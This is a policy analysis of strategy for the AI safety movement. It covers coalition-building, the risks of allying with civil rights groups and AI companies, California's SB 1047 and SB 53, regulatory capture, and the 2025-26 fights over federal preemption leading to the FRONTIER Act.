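Leicht argues that loss of control over AI is too complicated to attract a crowd, so a movement would have to recruit people who are worried about jobs, the environment or large technology companies. It would also need big, simple demands, whereas useful AI policy is technical and keeps changing. Its members couldn't tell whether they were succeeding, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners could count deaths, which allowed them to move from seat belts to car design to speed limits. Leicht therefore expects the movement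 to drift towards its members' other concerns, while politicians satisfy it with rules that do little about catastrophic risk.

He also fears that AI safety could lose support it already has. If donors pay to organise protests, opponents can call even genuine public concern manufactured. If some protesters behave badly, officials may stop listening to the experts too.

Leicht seems right about recruitment. Extinction ranked last in the message tests described earlier, and a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people. His point about measuring success is weaker than it was in 2025, because the incidents of summer 2026 gave campaigners events they can count. The count is an imperfect measure, since reported incidents could fall because companies were hiding them. Some useful demands also stay relevant longer than he suggests.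 Independent audits, for example, make sense however companies train their models, although a computing threshold may soon be out of date.

His fear about manufactured support is only partly convincing. Officials may discount letters and calls they can trace to one organiser, but they can still see from polls that most voters are wary of AI, even if someone paid for a protest.

The main argument for a movement is that experts have too little power to win alone. Transformer points out that the gains made by lobbying policymakers directly have been fragile. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its AI Act. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, says AI safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with groups that have power of their own. He thinks the protests that matter will be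 about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres.

Small expert groups have still succeeded without a mass movement, as with the creation of Britain's AI Security Institute, which companies had little reason to fight. McCoy's argument is more persuasive for binding federal rules, which would face much stronger opposition.

Even so, the allies he wants may not work well together. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects a broad alliance to attract passionate people who misunderstand the problem, and gives arguments over data centres' water use as an example. Rogers says the climate movement can contain very different groups because they all want to slow and reverse warming. Striking screenwriters, people who live near a planned data centre and researchers worried about superintelligence don't yet share a goal. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*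 suggests opposition to concentrated power as that goal, and recommends that at least some advocates talk to people in unions and churches.

Leicht instead proposes separate organisations that each represent a particular group, such as young people, workers or artists. So he and McCoy both think experts need allies with constituents, and disagree mainly about whether to join them in one movement. Separate organisations look like the better choice, because each can support a specific bill without having to defend everything the others believe. But an artists' group focused on copyright probably won't ask for rules on loss of control, so somebody else still has to.

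### What civil rights and AI ethics groups risk

Allying with AI safety groups also has drawbacks for their partners. Civil rights and AI ethics groups have long feared that talk of future catastrophe would draw attention away from harms AI causes now. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a version of this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors how automated systems affect people. They take long-term risks seriously, but think extreme claims about superintelligence, whether optimistic or pessimistic, make AI governance less effective. They want officials to focus on holding people accountable for AI.

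The disagreement is also about who decides which harms matter. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded an accelerator for people who make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that a solution designed without people like him would not benefit him. Content moderators in Nairobi are paid a couple of dollars an hour to view traumatic material. They could reasonably ask why their problem should wait, and few people in their position work in AI safety.

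Some civil rights groups worry about "safetywashing", where companies use safety research to look responsible without changing what they do. An alliance with groups that have friends inside those companies could make safetywashing easier.

Officials gave discrimination less weight than catastrophic risks in both the EU's code of practice and the renaming of Britain's institute, which gives these fears some support. Neither case shows that AI safety groups asked for this, but a civil rights group would be sensible to get its own clause into the agreed text before endorsing it.

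The two sides can work on the same problem without ranking harms. For example, AI safety groups opposed OpenAI's restructuring, and so did Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations that includes civil rights and labour groups. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, nonprofit leaders wanted to know whether assets created for public benefit would still serve the public. People worried about extinction or about local charities could ask the same question. Neither side had to give up its priorities to oppose the restructuring, which OpenAI completed in October 2025.

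### The cost of staying out

A group that stays out of a coalition has no say in the text the coalition agrees on. McCoy expects Congress to legislate on AI one way or another, and thinks the organised groups that take part will shape the result. If unions and civil rights groups agreed on a whistleblower bill covering discrimination and working conditions, an AI safety group might then ask them to protect employees who report dangerous test results even when the company has broken no law. The partners would have to reopen a settled agreement for an organisation that had done nothing for them, whereas the request would have been one of several if the group had joined at the start.

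Staying out of a coalition also weakens a group's standing with officials who want to know how many people support a measure. Recruiting other AI safety groups may not help much, because the congressional committees Lorenz studied responded to the variety of a bill's supporters rather than their number.

A group may not notice what it has lost, because it never sees the drafts that circulate among the partners. A clear warning sign is that the group first reads a bill on its own subject when the sponsor publishes it.

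## Alliances with AI companies

Unlike unions and parents' groups, a frontier developer can give AI safety groups first-hand evidence that a company could operate under the rules they want. But the developer would have to obey those rules, so it also has a financial interest in how every clause is written.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle took a job reviewing draft federal regulations and expected businesses to welcome his help in getting rid of costly ones. He wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that he was surprised to find some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed.

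Yandle named his theory of regulation after two groups that wanted laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted them because they closed legal sellers for the day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued more generally that social regulation lasts when both moral campaigners and businesses with a commercial interest demand it. The campaigners give politicians a reason they can state in public, and the businesses supply money and other political help.

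The two groups care about different details. Bootleggers would not have supported a ban on Sunday drinking, because they wanted people to keep drinking. Yandle's best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required all new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers, even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States did too, because power companies now had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West.

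A company can profit from a rule that also does what campaigners want. When the government protected the northern spotted owl by restricting logging on federal land, lumber prices rose and the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had forests of its own, did very well.

The bootleggers and Baptists theory is easy to apply after the fact, because almost any regulation helps some company. Yandle writes that bootleggers and Baptists are "everywhere". The theory is more useful for predicting which clauses a company will fight for. Yandle suggests looking for stricter limits on newcomers, exemptions for existing firms and requirements to use a particular technology. A company acting as a bootlegger should lose interest in a bill if those clauses are removed.

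A company that sincerely wants regulation should accept some clauses that cost it money without hurting its rivals more. It should also tell legislators the same thing in private as it says in public, and object when somebody weakens the bill, even if the change would save it money. None of these signs is conclusive. A company may oppose a clause because it is badly designed, expensive, or both, and its staff may disagree about which reason matters more. But an ally doesn't have to know the company's motive as long as it can predict what the company will do when legislators start trading clauses.

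### SB 1047 and Anthropic's amendments

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first big test of such an alliance in AI policy. Its sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action (a progressive economic group) and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA later supported the bill, while OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it.

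The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down before training began. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. They would also have had to hire outside auditors every year, starting in 2026, according to Inside Global Tech.

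On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would not support the bill as it stood, but would if the legislature made all the amendments Anthropic proposed. If the legislature made only some, Anthropic "may or may not" support the amended bill.

Anthropic objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement. Under the bill, the state could sue a company for having an inadequate safety plan even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might enforce the wrong ones. It wanted companies to publish a plan and tell the truth about it, but to decide for themselves what the plan contained. It also wanted a company to share legal liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

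Anthropic also asked the legislature to remove a proposed state agency called the Frontier Model Division and a requirement that cloud computing companies check their customers' identities. It wanted narrower whistleblower protections that excluded contractors. It also wanted the deadline for reporting a safety incident extended from 72 hours to 15 days, because the shorter deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident.

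Legislators accepted about half of Anthropic's proposed changes. They narrowed pre-harm enforcement and removed the proposed agency, but moved some of its powers to another part of the state government. They also kept the 72-hour deadline and the cloud provisions. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. Supporters of the bill counted this as an endorsement, which overstates Anthropic's position.

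The amendments did not satisfy other opponents. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged them in a letter to the Assembly's speaker but found "substantial problems" in what remained. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the industry also lobbied intensely against the bill.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security", and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a dangerous setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted a law based on more evidence.

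### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to write a report on regulating frontier models. The group's leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They published the final version in June 2025 and emphasised transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. They compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which had known for years that smoking caused cancer and hidden it.

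Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the report. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed strengthening the bill with yearly outside audits of whether companies were following their own safety plans. The audits would not start until 2030, which would give an auditing profession time to develop.

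By September, legislators had removed the audits. The committee's second analysis lists this among about a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covered. Companies would no longer have to publish their assessments of risks from models they used only internally, but would send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

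Anthropic endorsed the bill that month, and labour, civil society and AI safety groups also supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, and three other business groups, including CCIA, wanted more amendments. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047 (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* gives the date).

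| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Anthropic's requests, July 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Models above 10^26 calculations and $100 million in training costs | Same threshold, which the state could later raise | Models above 10^26 calculations, with most duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Required, with reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Required and public, with its content left to the company | Required and public, with its content largely left to the company |
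| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | State may act against an imminent catastrophe | No ban |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No request to remove them | None, but companies must disclose how they use outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None | None |
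| Whistleblowers | Employees, including those of contractors | Direct employees only | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Removed | None |
| Liability after a catastrophe | Depends partly on the quality of the plan | Depends partly on the quality of the plan | No such rule |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for repeat offences | No figure | $1 million |

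For a model that used $100 million of computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. The gap is larger for more expensive models because SB 53's maximum is fixed.

### What Anthropic's support bought and cost

SB 53 contains most of what Anthropic had asked for in 2024. The 15-day deadline is the clearest match, because Anthropic proposed that specific number and legislators had previously rejected it. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was responsible, since trade groups also wanted a weaker bill and Wiener needed one that the governor would sign after vetoing the last.

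The liability rule is better evidence of Anthropic's motives, because Anthropic had called it the core of its own proposal. Its letter to Newsom warned that if companies only had to publish their plans, they could publish very weak ones and risk nothing worse than public disapproval, so it considered some stronger incentive "essential". Anthropic still endorsed SB 53, which has penalties for breaking its rules but no liability rule or other strong incentive to write a good plan. It may have decided, as many AI safety groups did, that a weak law was better than none, but a company that wanted to look responsible while giving up little would also have endorsed the bill.

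SB 53 lacks the features Yandle associates with bootleggers. It spares small companies and puts the heaviest duties on the largest developers, including Anthropic, so it is a poor way to keep newcomers out. It could still help Anthropic against other large companies. Anthropic already had a safety plan and pointed out in 2024 that some competitors had none, or only vague ones. A law requiring all large developers to publish plans demands more new work from those competitors. AI safety groups also want these competitors to have plans, so the requirement can serve both them and Anthropic.

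Anthropic's support probably helped the sponsors mainly by splitting the industry. A legislator who hears that a bill will drive AI companies out of California can ask why one of them supports it. The research on federal regulations described earlier also found that lobbying by public interest groups alone was not associated with changes to the rules. But Anthropic's support was not enough by itself, since Newsom vetoed the first bill after receiving the company's letter.

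The sponsors of SB 1047 made concessions before they received Anthropic's letter. They gave up the new agency and much of the state's power to act before a catastrophe, and got a cautious statement that listed the company's remaining complaints. Anthropic had said it would promise support only if all of its amendments were adopted, so it broke no promise. The sponsors could have asked which smaller set of changes would be enough for a firm endorsement, and made those changes only once they had that endorsement.

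We can't conclude that Anthropic's support led to the removal of audits from SB 53. In July 2024 Anthropic had not asked for audits to be removed, although it later worried that the state would set the auditors' rules badly. The committee attributes the removal only to opponents' concerns. The sponsors' wish to avoid another veto may have mattered more than any company's request.

It's also hard to tell from Newsom's stated reasons what he would accept. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, yet most of SB 53 applies to an even smaller group of developers. Either the report and another year of evidence changed his mind, or the burden on companies had bothered him more than the size of the models. The second explanation fits the changes between the bills better, and it suggests that a veto message gives advocates only a partial guide to the next bill.

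New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. But New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which shows that a governor would sign a stricter deadline than California's 15 days.

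### How companies could capture AI policy

If a company helps write the rules it must follow, the rules may come to serve the company. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied this danger, which political scientists call regulatory capture, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused it. A good law that companies helped to write is therefore not capture.

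In January and February 2024 Wei interviewed AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. He showed them a table of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. There were 17 interviews, and the experts named these channels most often:

| Channel | Interviews | Example |
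|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Persuading officials that regulation would help China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with legislators |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for research, or for the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained its model |

Donations came up as an important channel in only four interviews, but the interviews took place before Leading the Future existed. The counts also reflect experts' opinions, not how often each channel changed a policy. Showing the experts a list may have reminded them of channels they would not have thought of themselves.

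Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US AI policy. They worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which is what people usually mean when they accuse an AI company of capture. One of the three said barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

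A former congressional staffer said that a large company may support regulation that requires what it already does, because it then has little to spend on compliance while its competitors have to catch up. This explanation fits SB 53 well. Several experts also worried that voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, would set the agenda for regulation, though Wei and colleagues add that this need not be harmful. Anthropic's letters recommended such policies as a model for the law, and SB 53 requires developers to have something similar. So Anthropic influenced the law partly by writing its policy first, more than a year before Wiener introduced SB 53.

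Whether that counts as capture depends on what the public interest is, and the experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. SB 53 may look like a useful first step to someone who mainly wants to prevent catastrophes, but like industry getting its way to someone who wanted audits.

Officials will need companies' help whatever they decide, because companies know the most about their own models. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this dependence makes AI regulation especially prone to capture, since officials who recognise their ignorance turn to companies that have a stake in the answer. Wei and colleagues recommend funding research from outside industry and building expertise within government, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. AI safety groups can also supply expertise, but those that depend on a company's money or data will have trouble contradicting it.

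Auditors can have the same problem. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace that auditor after a critical report. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in court. Another California bill, AB 1405, would in its 2025 form have required AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of conduct. A campaign that secures audits without rules like these may gain little.

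### Whether talk of catastrophe serves the industry

Some critics think AI safety groups help AI companies even without an alliance. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies. Tobacco executives responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to future catastrophes, which makes present harms such as discrimination look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

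He points out that in March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in AI development and then carried on with it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had helped to design. She later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

This sequence shows that officials can take extinction risk seriously and still regulate companies lightly, but not that the first caused the second. Von der Leyen had other reasons to weaken the Act, including worries about European competitiveness. OpenAI, Meta and Google also opposed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risk, which would be strange if talk of catastrophe protected companies from regulation. The industry arguments that Wei's experts described were mostly about competition with China and the value of innovation.

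Kayser-Bril's argument about attention is stronger. The EU's code of practice gave discrimination less weight than loss of control, and a company may well prefer questions about a future model to questions about a product it already sells. Attention can shift away from present harms even if everyone who warns about extinction is sincere. AI safety groups can reduce this risk by refusing to support bills on catastrophic risk that override existing protections against other harms.

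David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pigman (2026), in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*. Sacks and Kayser-Bril agree that companies talk about danger for commercial reasons, but Sacks thought that frightening people would produce too much regulation, while Kayser-Bril thinks it produces too little.

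Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had supported an exemption to protect start-ups. This is a good answer about SB 53, but it would be a weaker one about a licensing system, which could protect the companies that already had licences. Sacks, a technology investor, also had interests of his own. Wei and colleagues warn that some accusations of capture come from people who would benefit from no regulation, and give Andreessen Horowitz as an example.

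### Statements and spending

Companies can also ally with a campaign group that had opposed them. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, merged their rival proposals for a California ballot measure on children and AI chatbots. Common Sense Media no longer had to fight a wealthy company over the measure, and OpenAI gained a say in the wording and a partner that parents trust. This is close to Yandle's pattern, although we can't tell from the deal alone whether the merged text was better or worse for children. If such a campaign asks smaller groups for support, they should find out how much of its money comes from the company, because they are lending the campaign their reputations.

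How companies and their leaders spend money is often a better guide to their intentions than the agreements they sign. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and five other technology executives signed a White House accord on AI safety. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to make sure their systems did not hack into other people's computers. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no fine.

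Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives were stepping up their calls for federal safety rules while the super PAC spent millions on candidates who opposed restrictions. Charlie Blaettler of the Guardrails Alliance accused industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation" because they knew what the public thought.

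OpenAI said Brockman's donation was personal. Brockman had written in 2025 that being in favour of AI did not mean being against regulation, and someone could consistently support light federal rules while opposing strict ones. He also backed out of a second donation, but the first had already helped to pay for attacks on Alex Bores, who co-wrote a law requiring safety plans. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a similar law would probably give more weight to those attacks than to the accord.

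Anthropic's spending matches its public statements more closely. It funds Public First Action, which opposes federal preemption, and Amodei has called preemption "too blunt". This makes Anthropic a more predictable ally on that issue, but its donations give it influence over the groups that depend on them. If Anthropic accepted preemption in return for a federal law it liked, Public First Action would have to drop its opposition or risk losing its largest known donor.

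A company can also support regulation in public while its trade association lobbies against the bill. Wei and colleagues report that trade associations generally oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI, and that many companies are much less supportive in private than in public. A campaign can ask a company to support a particular text in writing and to get its trade association to at least stay neutral. A company that refuses both may still offer useful technical advice, but the campaign shouldn't count on its support when the bill comes to a vote.

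## The fights over federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. A broad coalition has helped defeat each attempt in Congress, but it has not persuaded Congress to pass a law it wants. Its members could block a bill while disagreeing about what should replace it. To pass one, they would have to settle at least some of those disagreements and win votes from former opponents.

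### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the provision for the Senate so that states that kept enforcing such laws would lose federal broadband money. The Federation of American Scientists (2025), which advises on science policy, urged senators to reject the provision because it could damage public trust in AI. Neither version would have replaced the state laws with federal safety rules.

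The moratorium's opponents had little in common beyond opposing it. They included the child-safety groups, populists and AI safety advocates described earlier. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors signed letters against it, and Demand Progress ran a campaign. The groups seem to have coordinated loosely, through joint letters and parallel campaigns. This was enough because they were asking senators to delete a provision, so nobody had to write an alternative.

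On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the coalition's strength, because Cruz himself was one of the 99. He had agreed on a five-year compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and gave up when she abandoned it.

The close Senate vote on the budget bill also helped the opponents. The bill passed later that day only because Vice President Vance broke a tie, so Republican leaders could not risk losing a vote over a side issue. Blackburn also had a local reason to object, since Tennessee has a law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices.

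Although she had done more than any other senator to defeat the moratorium, she was not against preemption in principle. In March 2026 she proposed the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would override state laws but add federal protections for children, creative work and conservative speech (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

### The defence bill and the executive order

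Cruz said in September 2025 that his idea was "not at all dead" (Butler, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, 2025). Supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 instead. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to make a state change it. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the new version removed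 many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Six Democratic senators introduced a bill to cancel the order (Maui Now, *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium*, 2026), but it had no Republican co-sponsors and Congress has not passed it.

### What the Great American AI Act offered

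The moratorium would have taken away state laws and given nothing in return. The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on 4 June 2026 would take some powers from states for three years in exchange for binding federal rules on the largest AI companies. Trahan told Hendrix, "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard." She called the draft an opening bid and asked critics for comments.

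The federal rules would have required companies that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety plan and follow it. Every six months, each company would have had to bring in a private auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. According to the draft's *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, the auditor would check whether the company was following its plan and whether the plan was good enough. California's SB 53 does not require either check.

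A company that broke the rules could have been fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. The maximum for a violation lasting 30 days would have been $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. State attorneys general could have asked a court to stop the company, so states would have kept some role in enforcement. The draft would also have established CAISI in law, authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, and allowed it to pay technical experts more than the usual government salaries. The center's existence would no longer have depended on the commerce secretary, as it had in 2025.

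In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. A state could still have punished a landlord whose AI system discriminated against tenants, but it could not have told the developer how to test the model during training. Trahan's office named two California laws that the draft would affect. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of the other require them to mark AI-generated content. The federal rules would have taken precedence over the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

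Trahan argued that the three-year limit on the freeze on state laws would force Congress to revisit the federal law and check whether it was working. But Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the audit and transparency rules would also expire after three years.

### Opponents and supporters of the draft

Some of Trahan's fellow Democrats objected at once. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Unions rejected it even though it would have required employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* quotes one of the consumer group's lawyers calling the draft "a disastrous proposal that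 Big Tech is celebrating".

The 130 groups that signed Demand Progress's letter denied that companies faced a patchwork of conflicting state AI laws. They said states had passed few AI laws and had deliberately made them consistent with one another. They wanted any national law to set a minimum that states could exceed: "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it" (quoted in Consumer Federation of America, 2026).

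Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, worked with ARI to lead a separate letter from 203 state lawmakers, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Moore's office. The signers feared that technology companies would use the preemption clause in court against state laws it was not meant to cover. Their concern answers Trahan's point that the draft protected laws on the use of AI, because judges, not the sponsors, would decide where development ends and use begins.

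MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* announced the advertisements on a Monday, three days before the draft became public. They asked Trahan's constituents to call her and sign a petition, and focused on risks to children and civil rights. ARI may have known what the draft would contain, but viewers could not yet compare the state powers at stake with the safety rules it proposed.

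When the draft appeared, ARI's president, Brad Carson, made the more general argument that preemption was a "generational mistake" because it would turn existing state laws from a floor into a ceiling while the technology was changing quickly, according to ArcaMax. In an April statement published by ARI, he had warned against replacing state laws with voluntary commitments and said a national framework should begin with mandatory testing. The June draft came much closer to such a framework than the White House's proposals had, but ARI still opposed it.

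Industry groups were friendlier, though cautious. TechNet, a trade association, later described the draft as "a constructive starting point". Reactions among AI safety groups varied. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, praised the cooperation between the parties.

### Whether safety groups rejected a good offer

Leicht argues in the July 2026 essay *The Flood* that the leading AI safety groups threw away real safety gains because of a strategy they had adopted a year earlier. They had decided that waiting would get them a better deal, because public concern was growing and states were passing laws. They had also committed themselves to the alliance that defeated the moratorium.

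Leicht writes that that alliance was good at blocking bills but agreed on too little to support one. Most child-safety groups, unions and populists would never give up state laws in return for narrow rules on AI safety. An AI safety group that accepted such a trade would lose them as allies, so it had to oppose the draft however useful the audits were.

He complains that ARI's ads ignored the safety rules and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One ad ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. He worries most about the effect on other legislators. A member of Congress might care about AI safety but disagree with the usual safety groups about copyright or privacy. After seeing what happened to Trahan, that member may decide that proposing a compromise is not worth the trouble.

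Leicht doesn't think ARI behaved unreasonably. He thinks the movement has so few organisations that when one or two choose the same strategy, none is left to try another. He wants donors to pay for several groups with different politics, so that some could support a bill like Trahan's while others opposed it. He also admits that he liked the draft and that it was unlikely to pass anyway.

One argument for ARI's strategy is that if the draft was going to fail, ARI lost little by opposing it, whereas supporting it could have made preemption the starting point for every later bill. State laws were also already in force, while the federal rules would have depended on an administration that had spent the previous six months attacking state regulation. And AI safety groups may need their allies more than they need any particular bill. Leicht himself sets out the argument that Democrats will lead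 on technology regulation and can't win without labour and child-safety groups. He takes it seriously but thinks it is too risky for the whole movement to rely on it.

On the text alone, Leicht is right that the safety gains were real. The audits and fines went well beyond California's law, so someone who cared only about catastrophic risk would prefer the status quo only if they expected a lot from future state laws. That expectation had some basis, because three states had passed frontier safety laws within about a year. But Governor Newsom's veto and the cuts to SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act show that strong rules are hard to get from states too.

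The evidence for lock-in is mixed. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, published by Senator Blackburn's office, lists ARI among the supporters of her bill, which also overrides state laws, so ARI did not refuse every form of preemption. But the bill offered protections for children and creative workers, which ARI's allies wanted and the June draft largely lacked. If ARI can accept preemption only when its allies also get something they want, it is still partly locked in.

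Leicht asks how many co-sponsors the campaign frightened away, but he doesn't name any. The public record suggests that the campaign had little effect on those who had already committed. Six representatives, three from each party, put their names to the June draft, and LegiScan lists the same six as the only sponsors of the bill that followed in July. The record can't show who considered joining and decided against it.

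### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

The June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if the sponsors had filed it as one bill. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, they split it into 11 bills and put the rules for frontier developers in a separate one, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They changed those rules considerably in seven weeks, as a comparison of the official summary of the draft with the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill from Lori Trahan's office shows.

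| | Draft of 4 June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of whether a company follows its plan | Every six months | Every year |
| Assessment of whether the plan is good enough | All developers with over $500 million in revenue | Continuous, but only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | The same, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
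| Stopping a dangerous model | Attorneys general could ask a court | The commerce secretary could order it |
| Federal office | CAISI, with $100 million a year | A new under secretary with power to write rules, and no stated budget |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting breaches of federal AI law | No protection in the summary |
| State laws overridden | Any law specifically about developing AI models | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
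| End of the override | After three years | No expiry date |

The emergency power was the biggest gain for AI safety groups. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The secretary could renew a final order only after finding that the danger still existed. The company could demand a hearing and appeal to a federal court. Auditors who found such a danger would have to report it to the secretary within 72 hours.

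Other parts of the bill were weaker than the draft. ARI objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the new under secretary would probably have less money than the draft gave CAISI. It adds that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models.

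The standard for an adequate safety plan is also loose. Under the bill, a plan is adequate if the company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could use this test to justify a lot of risk, depending largely on how strictly auditors interpret it. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees an advantage in this approach because auditors can adapt to new technology faster than Congress can rewrite technical standards.

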